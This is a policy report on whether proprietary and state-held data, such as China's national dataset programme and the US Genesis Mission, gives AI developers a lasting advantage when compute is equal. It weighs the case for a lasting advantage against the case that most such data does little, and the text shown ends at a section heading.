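# Proprietary and state-held data as a training advantage under equal compute

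## Training data and the idea of equal computing power

Large AI models are the product of computing power, data, and the methods engineers use to combine them. Suppose two states have equal computing power and equally good engineers, and each trains one large language model on 100,000 identical chips for 90 days. Both can download the public web. State A can also train on forty years of its citizens' medical files, on tax and court records, on fault logs from its railways and power stations, and on the reports of its intelligence services. State B either has no such archive or has one that its law bars developers from using. Does State A end up with the better model, and if so, how much better?

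Privileged data, such as State A's archive, is data that some developers can train on and others cannot, because a state, a firm or a licence controls access. State-held data is privileged data that a government collects or controls.

Equal compute means that two states have the same computing power for AI development. The United States and China probably do not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, estimates that American models are trained with more compute than Chinese ones. It relies on estimates because the American developers do not report their figures. Assuming equal compute is still useful because it removes differences in chips from the comparison and leaves differences in data. An agreement that limited chips could also push rivals towards equal compute.

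### How developers train a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers split text into tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word, and run it through the model. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, because they all help it predict the next token.

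Pre-training is the first and broadest phase of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers want large, varied datasets for this phase. They also clean the data by removing duplicates, filtering out bad pages and adjusting the mix of sources.

Post-training shapes the pre-trained model with far less material, which developers choose much more carefully. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on worked examples of the behaviour they want, such as a good answer to a legal question. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences or, for mathematics and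 code, a program that checks whether the answer is right. The amount of human material can be tiny compared with what the model generates. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, tens of millions of tokens of checkable human material led to trillions of tokens of generated text.

An archive can therefore be used in pre-training or post-training, in different forms. A hospital's free-text notes could be used for pre-training. A few thousand of its cases, each with symptoms, tests and a diagnosis that later events confirmed, could become graded tasks for post-training. So few cases would make almost no difference in pre-training.

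### Counting compute, and the compute multiplier

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers spend to train a model. For pre-training there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, which adds four operations per parameter. In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because the chips also have to generate the attempts and often run the grader.

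If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, 100,000 chips perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. This is a realistic size for a training run, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest runs up to 2025 at probably more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) cites about 20 tokens per parameter as the ratio that gets the best performance from a fixed amount of compute. With that ratio, the rule gives each state a model of about 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on about 32 trillion tokens.

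Suppose State A's archive holds a billion pages of 500 words each. That comes to about 625 billion tokens, or 2% of the total. An archive of that size is valuable only if its tokens contain something that the other 98% lack, or if engineers turn them into post-training tasks.

The compute multiplier puts any such benefit into a common unit. It is the factor by which better data or methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance:

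effective compute = compute multiplier × physical compute

If the archive makes training 3 times as effective (an invented number), State A's 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations are equivalent to 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> without it. State B would need 300,000 chips to match that in 90 days, or 270 days with the chips it has. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. At that pace, it takes eight to ten months to grow by a factor of 3.

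Epoch AI uses the same formula in an essay on software progress, but its multiplier counts better algorithms and better data together. Here the multiplier should count only privileged data, because nothing else may differ between the two states. This is difficult in practice because most of the evidence on the value of better data comes from work on curated public text. A developer who filters the web unusually well has an advantage, but it comes from skill, and a rival with access to the same web can learn to do the same.

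A multiplier also applies only to a particular test. Medical files might be worth a factor of 10 on clinical coding but a factor of 1, meaning no advantage, on mathematics. The multiplier can also change with the size of the training run. No finite multiplier applies when a fact is neither stated in State B's data nor implied by it, because no amount of further computation on that data will yield the fact. The AI researcher Will Depue makes this argument in *A Stargate for Data* about undocumented know-how, much of which exists only inside organisations or in people's heads.

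Equal compute covers more than one training run. Research and development takes up most of AI companies' compute spending, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A state that is short of data can partly make up for it by moving some of its chips from training to producing data.

### Kinds of privileged data, and who controls them

| Kind | Typical contents | Who controls it | Where training could use it |
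| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative and citizen records | Tax, welfare, court, school and health files | Ministries, local authorities, public hospitals | Pre-training for free text; post-training for cases with known outcomes |
| Scientific and classified holdings | Unpublished experiments, satellite images, weapons tests, intelligence reports | National laboratories, defence and intelligence agencies | Pre-training of specialist models; post-training in secure facilities |
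| Industrial and sensor data | Machine logs, maintenance records, recordings from vehicles and robots | Manufacturers, utilities, state-owned firms | Pre-training of models for machines; realistic tasks for post-training |
| Records of product use | Conversations, edits, corrections, ratings | Companies that run AI products and online platforms | Mostly post-training |
| Licensed works | Books, journals, news archives, paid databases | Publishers, authors, database owners | Mostly pre-training |
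| Commissioned data | Examples, tasks and gradings that paid experts make to order | AI developers and their data vendors | Mostly post-training |

These kinds of data are privileged to very different degrees. No foreign developer can buy State A's intelligence reports, but anyone with enough money can approach a publisher or hire experts. Access to licensed and commissioned data therefore depends on a developer's wealth, or on how strict the copyright regime is, at least as much as on which government the developer is under.

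Who controls data also depends on how a country organises its economy. A power station's fault logs, for example, may be state-held data in one country and proprietary data held by a private company in another. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, reports that government agencies and state-owned enterprises accounted for most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange, China's first marketplace for datasets, as of 2023.

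The value of specialist data is clearer for narrow models than for general-purpose ones. Epoch AI expects such data to be crucial when nothing learned from other data carries over to the problem, and when collecting the data takes special knowledge or equipment. Its example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which needed existing databases of structures that laboratories had determined by experiment. Those databases were public, so AlphaFold is not evidence for the value of privileged data. For general-purpose models, Epoch AI lists kinds of data likely to become more valuable, such as hard problems with checkable solutions, but concedes that there is little empirical evidence to draw on.

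A model can also use an archive without training on it, by searching it while answering a question. There is less to gain from training on records that a model can look up. A ministry might get most of the benefit of its files from a model that searches them but was trained without them.

### Why public text no longer separates leading developers

AI companies all have access to roughly the same public web. Common Crawl, a free archive, held more than 300 billion web pages in early 2026, according to *Rethinking AI data from scraping to sustainable and ethical data sharing*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Depue thinks leading models have felt so similar because companies trained them on substantially the same internet. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls public text a commodity input that confers little competitive advantage. Outsiders cannot directly check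 how similar the training data is. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the size of the training sets for several of their largest models. It is still reasonable to infer that the data is similar, because public text is free to copy. The remaining difference is how well each company filters it.

The supply is also finite, and forecasts of when it will run out have changed. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up high-quality public text by 2024. They estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. In 2024 they raised their estimate of the usable stock to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. By then, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text, which is far more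 plentiful, can outperform the curated collections, and that models can train on the same text several times without much loss.

The new forecast gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for the year in which developers would be using the full stock. The date depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters they use in training. At the most efficient ratio, the stock is enough for a run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, about 170 times what the two imaginary states have, and Villalobos and colleagues expected runs of that size in 2028. But developers often overtrain, using more text than is most efficient for a smaller model that is cheap to run. Overtraining by a factor of 5 moved the date to 2027, and a factor of 100 moved it to 2025.

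Villalobos and colleagues left private data out of their count. They thought developers were unlikely to use data such as instant messages at scale, because of legal obstacles and because the data is split among competing platforms. These reasons are good when private companies have to negotiate with one another under existing law, but weaker for a state that can change the law and order the platforms to pool their records.

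Later publications have mostly kept the forecast. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the stock at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> tokens and said leading training runs could use all of it before 2030. It did not expect data as a whole to run out by then, because images, video and audio might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, and model-written text could add tens of trillions of tokens a year. In 2026 Stanford HAI still cited the window of 2026 to 2032. It also reported that leading researchers say the good human text is already used up, which they call "peak data". In August 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described the open web as largely exhausted.

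Those last statements go somewhat further than the published numbers support. Disclosed training sets reach tens of trillions of tokens, perhaps a tenth of the 300 trillion. Part of the gap exists because the 300 trillion counts the same text more than once. The rest may exist because developers discard most of what they collect, or because their undisclosed training sets are much larger. New web pages will not add much useful training data, because AI now generates about half of newly published online content, according to a count by the firm Graphite that Stanford HAI reproduces.

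Developers already pay for data that the web does not contain. Amazon licensed *New York Times* content for training in May 2025, and Depue estimates that spending on data vendors is roughly $7 billion a year, not counting data that AI companies collect themselves.

### Substitutes for an archive, and limits on compute

One way State B can respond is with synthetic data, which is training data that a model writes or transforms. A developer might have a model rewrite a messy web page as a textbook passage, or produce ten thousand variants of one exercise. Producing synthetic data takes compute, but it does not require anyone's permission to open an archive.

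A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated task in which a model learns from its own attempts, which are scored by an automatic or model-run grader. For example, an environment could consist of a copy of an accounting program, a stack of invoices to enter and a script that checks the ledger afterwards. Whoever builds the environment still has to know what the real task looks like, which is one way proprietary or state-held data could still give an advantage.

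Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. State B could send questions to State A's model and train its own model on the answers. It might then gain some of the value of State A's archive without any records leaving State A. Distillation requires access to a model that is already better at the task.

In an agreement between states, a compute cap limits the chips a party may hold or the operations it may use in training. Breakout time is how long a party that leaves or breaks the agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. Better data could shorten breakout time even if the party added no chips.

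### The points in dispute

Whether State A's archive gives it a lasting lead depends on several things about which informed people disagree:

- How much computing power better data is worth, and whether results from curated public text carry over to privileged data at all.
- Which held data help, and whether they improve a general-purpose model or only a narrow one that does the archive's own kind of work.
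- Whether synthetic data and reinforcement-learning environments can replace an archive, and how much of State B's equal compute that would use up.
- Whether law makes access unequal. Two states may hold much the same records and differ only in who may train on them.
- Whether the advantage stays inside the country once other people can use, copy or distil the model.

Under a compute cap, the two states can agree to the same number of operations and still end up with unequal models if State A's multiplier is well above 1.

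## The case that privileged data is a lasting national advantage

Many officials and data companies in China and the United States would expect State A to gain a lasting lead. The idea is older than today's language models. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture investor, former head of Google China and author of *AI Superpowers* (2018), compared data to oil and China to Saudi Arabia. He thought researchers had already made the main discoveries in AI, so the next gains would go to whoever had the most data to apply them to. Most AI products at the time learned one narrow task, such as recognising faces, transcribing speech or recommending things to buy, from a great many examples.

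The argument is now more about kinds of data that nobody can download than about the quantity of consumer data.

### The argument

Leading developers already have the public web, so another copy is worth little to them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission locates the scarce data inside firms and institutions, in industrial and operating records, paywalled databases, and recordings from machines and sensors that never reach the internet. Chinese standards-setters drew a similar line in August 2025, when they sorted training data into three tiers, according to *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026). For a hypothetical steelworks, the lowest tier would hold an encyclopaedia article on blast furnaces, and the middle tier a journal article on furnace chemistry. The top tier, which the standards-setters rate as highly sensitive, would hold the only clearly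 privileged data of the three, the plant's own log of what its operators did each time a furnace drifted out of range.

Markets are slow to bring such logs together. Each plant records events in its own format, its managers fear giving away trade secrets, and a buyer can't tell what a log is worth before training on it. A plant may also have recorded a given fault only twice, so its log is of little use until it is combined with fifty others. A government can order its ministries and state-owned firms to catalogue what they hold, impose one format, pay for the cleaning, and change any law that is in the way. *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage* (Laurie Chen, Reuters, 2026) reports that Mike Kuiken, the Commission's vice chair, thinks China has done much of this in about five years. He credits China with consolidating, labelling and refining its data, and getting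 it quickly to organisations that can use it.

Data also differs from Lee's oil in that the same log can train a hundred models without being used up. China's plan for 2024 to 2026, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, lists "efficiency gains through reuse" among its aims. Deploying a model then produces new data. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters, and doctors correct the drafts. The corrections show where the model fails, and the developer trains the next version on them. More hospitals adopt the better version and produce more corrections. Chinese officials call this cycle the data flywheel.

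The claim that the advantage lasts depends mostly on a feedback loop in which users correct a deployed model and their corrections help train the next one. Pooling records gives only a head start, since a rival government can pass a law and pool its own. To get ten years of corrections from hospitals, the rival would have to deploy its own models just as widely, and by then the leader's models would have improved again.

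### China's data programme

China has gone furthest in acting on this argument. Its 2016 five-year plan called data a "basic strategic resource", and in April 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, the country's cabinet, named data a factor of production beside land, labour, capital and technology. According to the Commission, Beijing let firms earn money from data only after it had the legal means to oversee them, chiefly through laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A 2022 policy, the Data Twenty Articles, then separated the rights to hold data, to process it and to run products made from it. The policy leaves ownership unsettled, so a developer can get the use of hospital records without anyone deciding whether they belong to the patient or the hospital.

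China launched its National Data Administration in October 2023. Its tasks are to plan the digital economy, build basic rules for data, and coordinate how the country shares and develops its data resources, according to Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026).

Data exchanges are state-supervised marketplaces. A seller lists a dataset, and a buyer obtains either a copy or a connection through which its software can request current records. The exchange verifies both parties and logs the transaction. Exchanges handled or registered under 5% of China's data transactions in 2021 and about 20% in 2024. The largest each trade more than 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) a year, which is still small in a market that some estimates put above 200 billion yuan. Private firms mostly prefer to deal with each other directly. Stokols (2026), in *China's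 National Data Group 国家数据集团*, quotes an executive at a Shanghai analytics firm who sees the exchanges mainly as an outlet for the public sector. That role is still useful to a government that wants to get state-held data to developers.

China's accounting rules, in force since January 2024, give firms a reason to put their data in order. Suppose a power company spends 10 million yuan on cleaning its fault logs. Under American or international rules, the company records the money as a cost, which reduces its profit for the year by that amount. Under the Chinese rules, it can record the logs as an asset worth 10 million yuan. By December 2025, 136 listed companies had put a total of 3.8 billion yuan (about $560 million) of data on their balance sheets. This is weak evidence that the data is worth anything for training, because firms partly wanted to make their finances look healthier. In June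 2026 the authorities stopped approving new securities backed by data, after local governments' financing companies had used them to get around borrowing limits.

The part of the programme closest to AI training is a drive to build datasets. The Administration has coordinated 26 ministries and promotes an "AI-Ready" standard, which grades a dataset on whether developers can train on it with little further processing and whether it measurably improves a model's performance. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), an international body that China hosts, the ministries chose 104 pilot cases, and the country had more than 100,000 datasets by the end of 2025.

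In June 2026 the Administration issued a plan for the period to the end of 2028. Hoffman counts 19 sectors in it, among them scientific research, manufacturing, health care and public security, and five newer fields such as autonomous driving and robotics. CSET has translated the draft of April 2026, the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). The draft provides for:

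- datasets for every phase of training, from pre-training through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to evaluation;
- a register of certified experts to annotate data, since post-training needs professional knowledge more than simple labels;
- synthetic data where real examples are scarce or expensive to collect;
- a somewhat wider fair-use exception in copyright, and flexible regulation while models are in training;
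- data purchases as a budget item, with government departments, state-owned firms and AI companies taking the lead.

The final version added one sector, social credit, to the draft's list. Courts, tax offices, police and market regulators use the social credit system to share records on people and companies.

The targets for 2028 contain no numbers, so it would be hard to show that China had missed them. *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (*People's Posts and Telecommunications News*, 2026) summarizes them as "a range of" datasets proven in use and a cycle from data to value that largely works.

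The datasets stay with the bodies that made them. A national platform, in trial operation since 29 April 2026, catalogues them so that officials can see what exists and developers can search the list. Hoffman thinks economic growth is only part of the purpose. Exchanges must give data to the police and the security services on demand, and she expects the shared datasets to make social credit and public-security systems more effective.

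On 20 October 2026 the Chinese government inaugurated China National Data Group, with 30 billion yuan of registered capital. According to Stokols, the State Council's asset regulator holds 20%, the three telecom operators 15% each and the two big grid companies 12.5% each, so its owners include firms with vast telephone and electricity records. *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value* (2026) reports that the group has promised datasets and text collections for AI developers. In China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026), Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang predicts that the group will help the country build new competitive advantages. The group is six weeks old, so there are no results to judge yet.

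### How much data China has assembled

The official totals have grown very fast. In June 2025, the Administration counted more than 35,000 "high-quality datasets" totaling more than 400 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Its director reported more than 500 petabytes by September 2025. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) gives a total of 1,565 petabytes at the end of June 2026 and reports that about 140,000 people annotate data in seven pilot cities. Gulf Daily News (2026), relying on Xinhua, puts the August total at 1,815 petabytes in more than 126,000 datasets.

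A token of English text takes up about five bytes, so the 32 trillion tokens in the imaginary training run come to roughly 0.16 petabytes, and the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for all usable public text come to about 1.5 petabytes. China's reported total is more than a thousand times that. Nearly all of it must therefore be images, video, sensor readings and scientific measurements. Volume is a poor guide to content in such data, since one camera above a production line can record terabytes of uneventful footage.

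The totals also mix public and privileged data. The official classification includes material from encyclopaedias and internet platforms, and the published figures do not separate this material from the internal records in the top tier. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 1,815 petabytes a foreign developer could have collected.

Xinhua reports that China produced 52.26 zettabytes of data in 2025 (a zettabyte is a million petabytes), about 27% of the world's total. All the high-quality datasets together amount to one part in 29,000 of China's output that year. Those who believe in the advantage can point to the rest as an enormous reserve. Much of it is probably not worth keeping, though, since a separate official figure for "active" data in 2025 is just 1.67 zettabytes.

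### What analysts conclude from the programme

In an August 2026 brief warning Congress, the Commission's staff argue that China has aimed its exchanges, accounting rules and industrial data programmes at the data that is still scarce. They also see a structural advantage in China's manufacturing base, because factories produce more data as they install more robots. They point out that the United States has not made a comparable decision to treat data as an economic asset. Its federal agencies hold large agricultural, geological and health-research collections but are not required to value them. The staff suggest that Congress consider a national data strategy and a six-month deadline for agencies to list and value their holdings.

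The brief's evidence is about policy and consists of laws, trading volumes, and examples of firms that used public data to plan deliveries or speed up licensing. It does not compare a model trained with Chinese industrial data to one trained without it, and the staff acknowledge that much of the data on offer is of poor quality. Their wording is also more careful than that of the Reuters headline. They wrote that China "could build on" its advantage, while the headline stated that China's data dominance gives it an advantage.

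Meredith Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race*, a July article in the *South China Morning Post*, reports that analysts regard language data as a "more winnable" arena for China than chips, where American export restrictions hold it back. Data could be more winnable than chips and still matter less, and the comparison with chips doesn't apply between two states with equal compute.

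Chen's subject is also narrower than her headline. She describes a national effort to build up Chinese-language text and set technical standards and rules for it. Some of that text is in closed archives, but much Chinese writing is on public websites that foreign developers can also collect. The effort might give China models that handle Chinese better without giving it much privileged data.

Chinese officials make a more ambitious version of this argument. In *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设*, Qiu (2026) reports for the *People's Daily* on a meeting that the National Data Administration held in Xiamen in November. According to the organisers, AI companies used to ask whether any data existed and now ask for the right data, in sufficient quantity and of high quality. The organisers want China to turn its many real-world settings for AI into a data advantage, and that advantage into better models and more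 competitive industries. This is the flywheel argument again, starting from the size and variety of the Chinese economy.

### American versions of the argument

The American government makes a similar claim about science. *Launching the Genesis Mission*, President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025 (Federal Register), describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest collection of their kind. It orders the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, to train scientific foundation models on them, meaning large models that users can adapt to many tasks. The department must build a platform that connects supercomputers and AI models to open, government and company datasets. It must also vet outside users and apply the rules on classified information and exports. Only approved developers would therefore have access to the more sensitive datasets, which makes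 those datasets privileged data.

The Genesis Mission has grown quickly in its first year. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports more than 15 participating agencies and roughly $5 billion in research investment. A shared platform called the American Science Cloud gives 342 organisations access to models, datasets and computing. In October 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported 297 projects in the first year. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission Consortium*, reports that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have contributed to a pool of AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes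 that Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, has had to dispute reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Mission.

Most of these numbers measure what has gone into the Mission. Laboratory directors describe specialised early uses. One team is modelling the gases that escape when nuclear waste is turned into glass, and another is designing fusion power plants. Brian Spears, the Mission's technical director, promises a flywheel effect here too. Even if he is right, these projects are evidence about narrow scientific models, and improvements in those do not imply improvements in general-purpose models.

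China has its own scientific archive, Aocang. The Shanghai government's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026) describes it as a Chinese Academy of Sciences collection with more than 320 petabytes of scientific data, 150 million papers and 120 million patents. Much of the published literature must be the same in both countries, so a lead in science would have to come from unpublished material that only one of them has, such as the results of failed experiments or measurements from a unique instrument.

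Scale AI, an American company that sells training data and the services of experts who make it, extends the argument to commissioned data. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) argues that a dataset made to order contains the knowledge of the experts who wrote it and reveals the priorities of the laboratory that paid for it, so a rival who buys it gains the knowledge and learns where American AI is heading. Scale refuses to sell data to Chinese laboratories or train models for them, and Fenkell wants every data supplier that serves the American military to commit clearly to the United States and its allies.

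Scale has a commercial interest in this. It works for the American military, its systems run on classified networks, and the standard Fenkell proposes would hold competitors to a restriction that Scale has already accepted. The post ends with an invitation to hire the company's experts. Fenkell's point about priorities is still good, since a list of commissioned tasks shows what a laboratory is trying to teach its next model. The claim about lasting advantage is weaker, because he gives no estimate of how far such sales narrow the American lead, and a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy from American suppliers can hire its own physicists and lawyers. The register of expert annotators in China's draft plan would make that easier.

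### Predictions that could be checked

The most direct test of this advantage is to train the same model twice with the same compute, once with the privileged data and once without. Neither the Commission nor Fenkell offers a compute multiplier, but China may already have the results needed to calculate one. A dataset cannot score well under the AI-Ready standard unless it measurably improves a model, so evaluators should have results from before and after the dataset was used. If the Administration published these results with the amount of compute involved, outsiders could calculate a multiplier for each dataset. If privileged data is a lasting advantage, the gain should also persist as models get larger. A shrinking gain would mean that the larger models were learning the same things from public text.

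The advantage should also vary by task. Compared with American models that used similar training compute, Chinese models should do best on work closely related to the pooled records, such as diagnosing grid faults or coding Chinese hospital files. They should have no edge in mathematics, where most of the useful material is public or easy to generate. An equal gap across all tasks would suggest better methods or a mistaken estimate of compute.

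If the datasets are as valuable as officials believe, another sign should be that AI companies buy them with their own money. The draft plan asks AI companies, along with government departments and state-owned firms, to take the lead in buying data to "cultivate a market consensus on paying for data". The amount of data private developers have chosen to buy should be clear by 2028.

The Genesis Mission executive order requires an annual report on "measurable scientific advances", among other things. The useful comparison would be between a model trained on closed federal data and a general-purpose model that can only search the same data. If the two performed about equally well, the value would come from access to the records, and training on them would add little.

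The data flywheel has to be tested over a longer period. If it gives a lasting advantage, a country that deployed AI in an industry several years after another should stay behind even once it has the same compute and equally good engineers. If it catches up within a few months of deploying its own models, the other country's early lead in data gave it only a few months' advantage.

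## The case that most privileged data does little for frontier models

Sceptics doubt that adding State A's archive would do much for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), though they accept that governments and large companies hold enormous archives. Most records have little to do with the skills on which these models compete, and many are unfit for training. China, the usual example of a data-rich country, is short of ordinary Chinese text.

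### What a tax file can teach

A state might hold 100 million tax returns, all on the same form. After pre-training on a few thousand of them, a model can predict the form's wording almost perfectly, but the names, addresses and amounts remain uncertain. The amounts follow some patterns, since people with high incomes tend to claim larger deductions, but a sample of a few hundred thousand returns would probably reveal most of these patterns. The rest is arbitrary, so a model can only memorise it, which helps with no other task. The rules for filling in the form are worth learning, but they are in the tax code, which State B can download.

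Traffic camera footage is as repetitive as tax records. Neither contains worked proofs or corrected programs, so a model can't learn mathematics or programming from them. If most of State A's archive is like this, the archive's compute multiplier is close to 1 on everything except tax and traffic, regardless of its size.

Matt Sheehan made an early version of this argument in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), published a year after Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*. He compared data to labour, because a country with many workers still needs them to have the right skills and be where the work is. He then scored China and the United States on five dimensions, but admitted the scores were relatively subjective.

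| Dimension | Meaning | Sheehan's judgement in 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | Number of users and examples | Chinese firms grew faster at home, but American firms reached more people: Facebook had 2.3 billion users and WeChat 1.1 billion |
| Depth | How much of a person's behaviour the data covers | China ahead, because city dwellers ordered meals, hired bicycles and booked appointments by phone |
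| Quality | Accuracy, and consistent storage in a form computers can read | United States ahead, with more reliable data and more of it in digital form |
| Diversity | Variety of people and situations | United States ahead, thanks to users around the world |
| Access | Whether developers can obtain the data | China ahead on footage of public places, though many camera systems could not store or combine it well |

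Sheehan was writing about products such as shopping recommendations and face recognition. Depth, one of China's strengths in his table, matters much less for a language model. A record of bicycle hires helps an app guess what its user wants next but helps with little else. The move from narrow products to general-purpose models has therefore made his warning about volume more relevant than it was in 2019.

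In 2020, CSET's *Messier than Oil* asked whether China's data would help it build better military AI. It rejected comparisons of total data volume and argued that the advantage in each application goes to the country that first has data digitally stored, cleaned, labelled and ready to train an algorithm. It also expected commercial data to transfer badly to the battlefield. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example that traffic data from civilian self-driving cars would not help a self-driving tank in a landscape full of shell holes. *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data* (He and Arcesati, 2023) similarly argues that records of train journeys can be useless for tracking military targets but crucial to a company that makes railway equipment.

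The railway company example also supports the usual reply, that specialised abilities may depend on specialised records. Face recognition is the clearest Chinese case. According to He and Arcesati, many firms in that industry grew because the police gave them biometric data on the population. State-held data helped a national industry in this case, though with one narrow task.

Health records may be another case. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July. One firm said it had free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year. A leading Shanghai hospital presented a model that predicts major heart problems over the next ten years, with an AUC of about 0.78. This means that, given a random patient who later has such a problem and one who doesn't, the model gives the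 first a higher risk score about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The hospital's findings came from a study that followed 150,000 people for 15 years. That is one two-thousandth of the firm's figure, which suggests that careful follow-up can matter more than volume. Without a comparison model trained on other data, the score does not show how much the privileged records added.

Chinese practitioners seem to have accepted much of the relevance argument. Speakers at the Beijing and Shanghai meetings that Graylin and colleagues attended repeatedly advised against building a dataset before identifying a use for it. Many medical AI companies were more interested in single-purpose products than in general medical models, partly because those products are easier to get paid for.

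The argument is weakest for records that contain reasoning. A tax inspector's memo on why a company's accounts do not add up is much closer to a worked proof than the company's tax return. Court files, engineers' accident investigations and the source code of state-owned firms are similar. The useful part of State A's archive may consist mostly of such documents, in which case it is far smaller than the whole archive.

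### Archives in poor condition

Even if the archive contains relevant records, State A's engineers still have to find them, get permission to use them and work out what they mean. In 2016 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, cited an estimate that government bodies held more than 80% of the country's information and data resources, as he tried to get them to open their files. A 2015 plan had already called for a single platform through which government bodies would share data by the end of 2018. In 2019 the consultancy China Policy's *public data remains siloed* reported that the platform had yet to appear. In 2023 research by He and Arcesati found that state bodies outside the surveillance industry were still guarding their data closely.

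The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that 85% of the data on China's open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023. It cites think-tank publications by Ran Guo (2026) and by He and Arcesati (2024), but does not explain what counted as incomplete. The term could cover both a table with one empty column and a table missing half its rows, which is a much bigger problem.

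More importantly, the 85% figure describes data that governments have published. By 2025, China's local and provincial governments had put 478,205 datasets on 257 open platforms, though some of these require a Chinese account. *Unleashing the Value of Open Government Data* (Wang, 2025) reports that outsiders have shown only lukewarm interest in using such data. Unpublished data could be better, if agencies publish only what they don't value, or it could be worse, since no outside user has been able to complain about it. The 85% figure is therefore a reason to be suspicious of privileged data, but it doesn't measure that data's quality.

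The official exchanges have not solved the problem. The Commission found that their listings are often duplicates or of low quality, and most trade takes place elsewhere. Its trading figures for Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing add up to about 10 billion yuan in 2023, or at most about 5% of the estimated national market. This estimate is uncertain because the Chinese reports behind it often do not specify whether a total covers one year or several. The higher share of 20% for 2024 counts transactions, including ones that the exchanges merely registered. Low trading volumes on the exchanges do not show that the data is useless for training, since two firms can exchange excellent data under a private contract.

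The large technology companies withhold their data. The Commission reports that they see it as a competitive advantage and distrust the state-run exchanges, especially since the government's crackdown on the industry began in 2020. Many other companies have accumulated vast operational data without building the systems to manage it as an asset, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Rush to Financialize Data Runs Ahead of the Market* (2026).

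China is also testing "trusted data spaces", secure rooms where several companies can build a model from pooled data without seeing each other's original data. Guo visited one in Shanghai for the report by Graylin and colleagues and concluded that incentives are the biggest obstacle, because companies are reluctant to contribute their key data.

Standards and pooling could fix much of this. In May 2024, 24 exchanges agreed to use common naming rules and procedures, and in 2025 the government issued guidelines on labelling text, images, video and audio. ChinaTechNews' *AI Drives Systemic Expansion of China’s National Data Infrastructure, Experts Say* (2026) cites an official survey in which the share of leading enterprises that train models on external data had risen from 54%. This is weak evidence for pooling, because "external" data could include text from the public web.

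Models can now do some of the cleaning too, and this takes little compute. At two operations per active parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters could read all 625 billion tokens of State A's hypothetical archive and write a clean version of the same length using about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is less than 0.1% of the compute for State A's training run. But cleaning cannot recover missing information, so a case is still useless as a graded task if the doctor never recorded the final diagnosis.

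A government can also force a reluctant owner to share data. Ant Group, the Chinese payments and lending company, reportedly resisted official requests for consumer data. From 2021 the authorities made it restructure and share its consumer credit data with a joint venture partly owned by the central bank. Such pressure works on one company at a time, and it may make other companies more careful about what they reveal.

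The poor condition of data therefore seems to delay its use rather than permanently prevent it, at least where the missing information exists somewhere. China's record suggests the delay can last many years.

### Too little Chinese text

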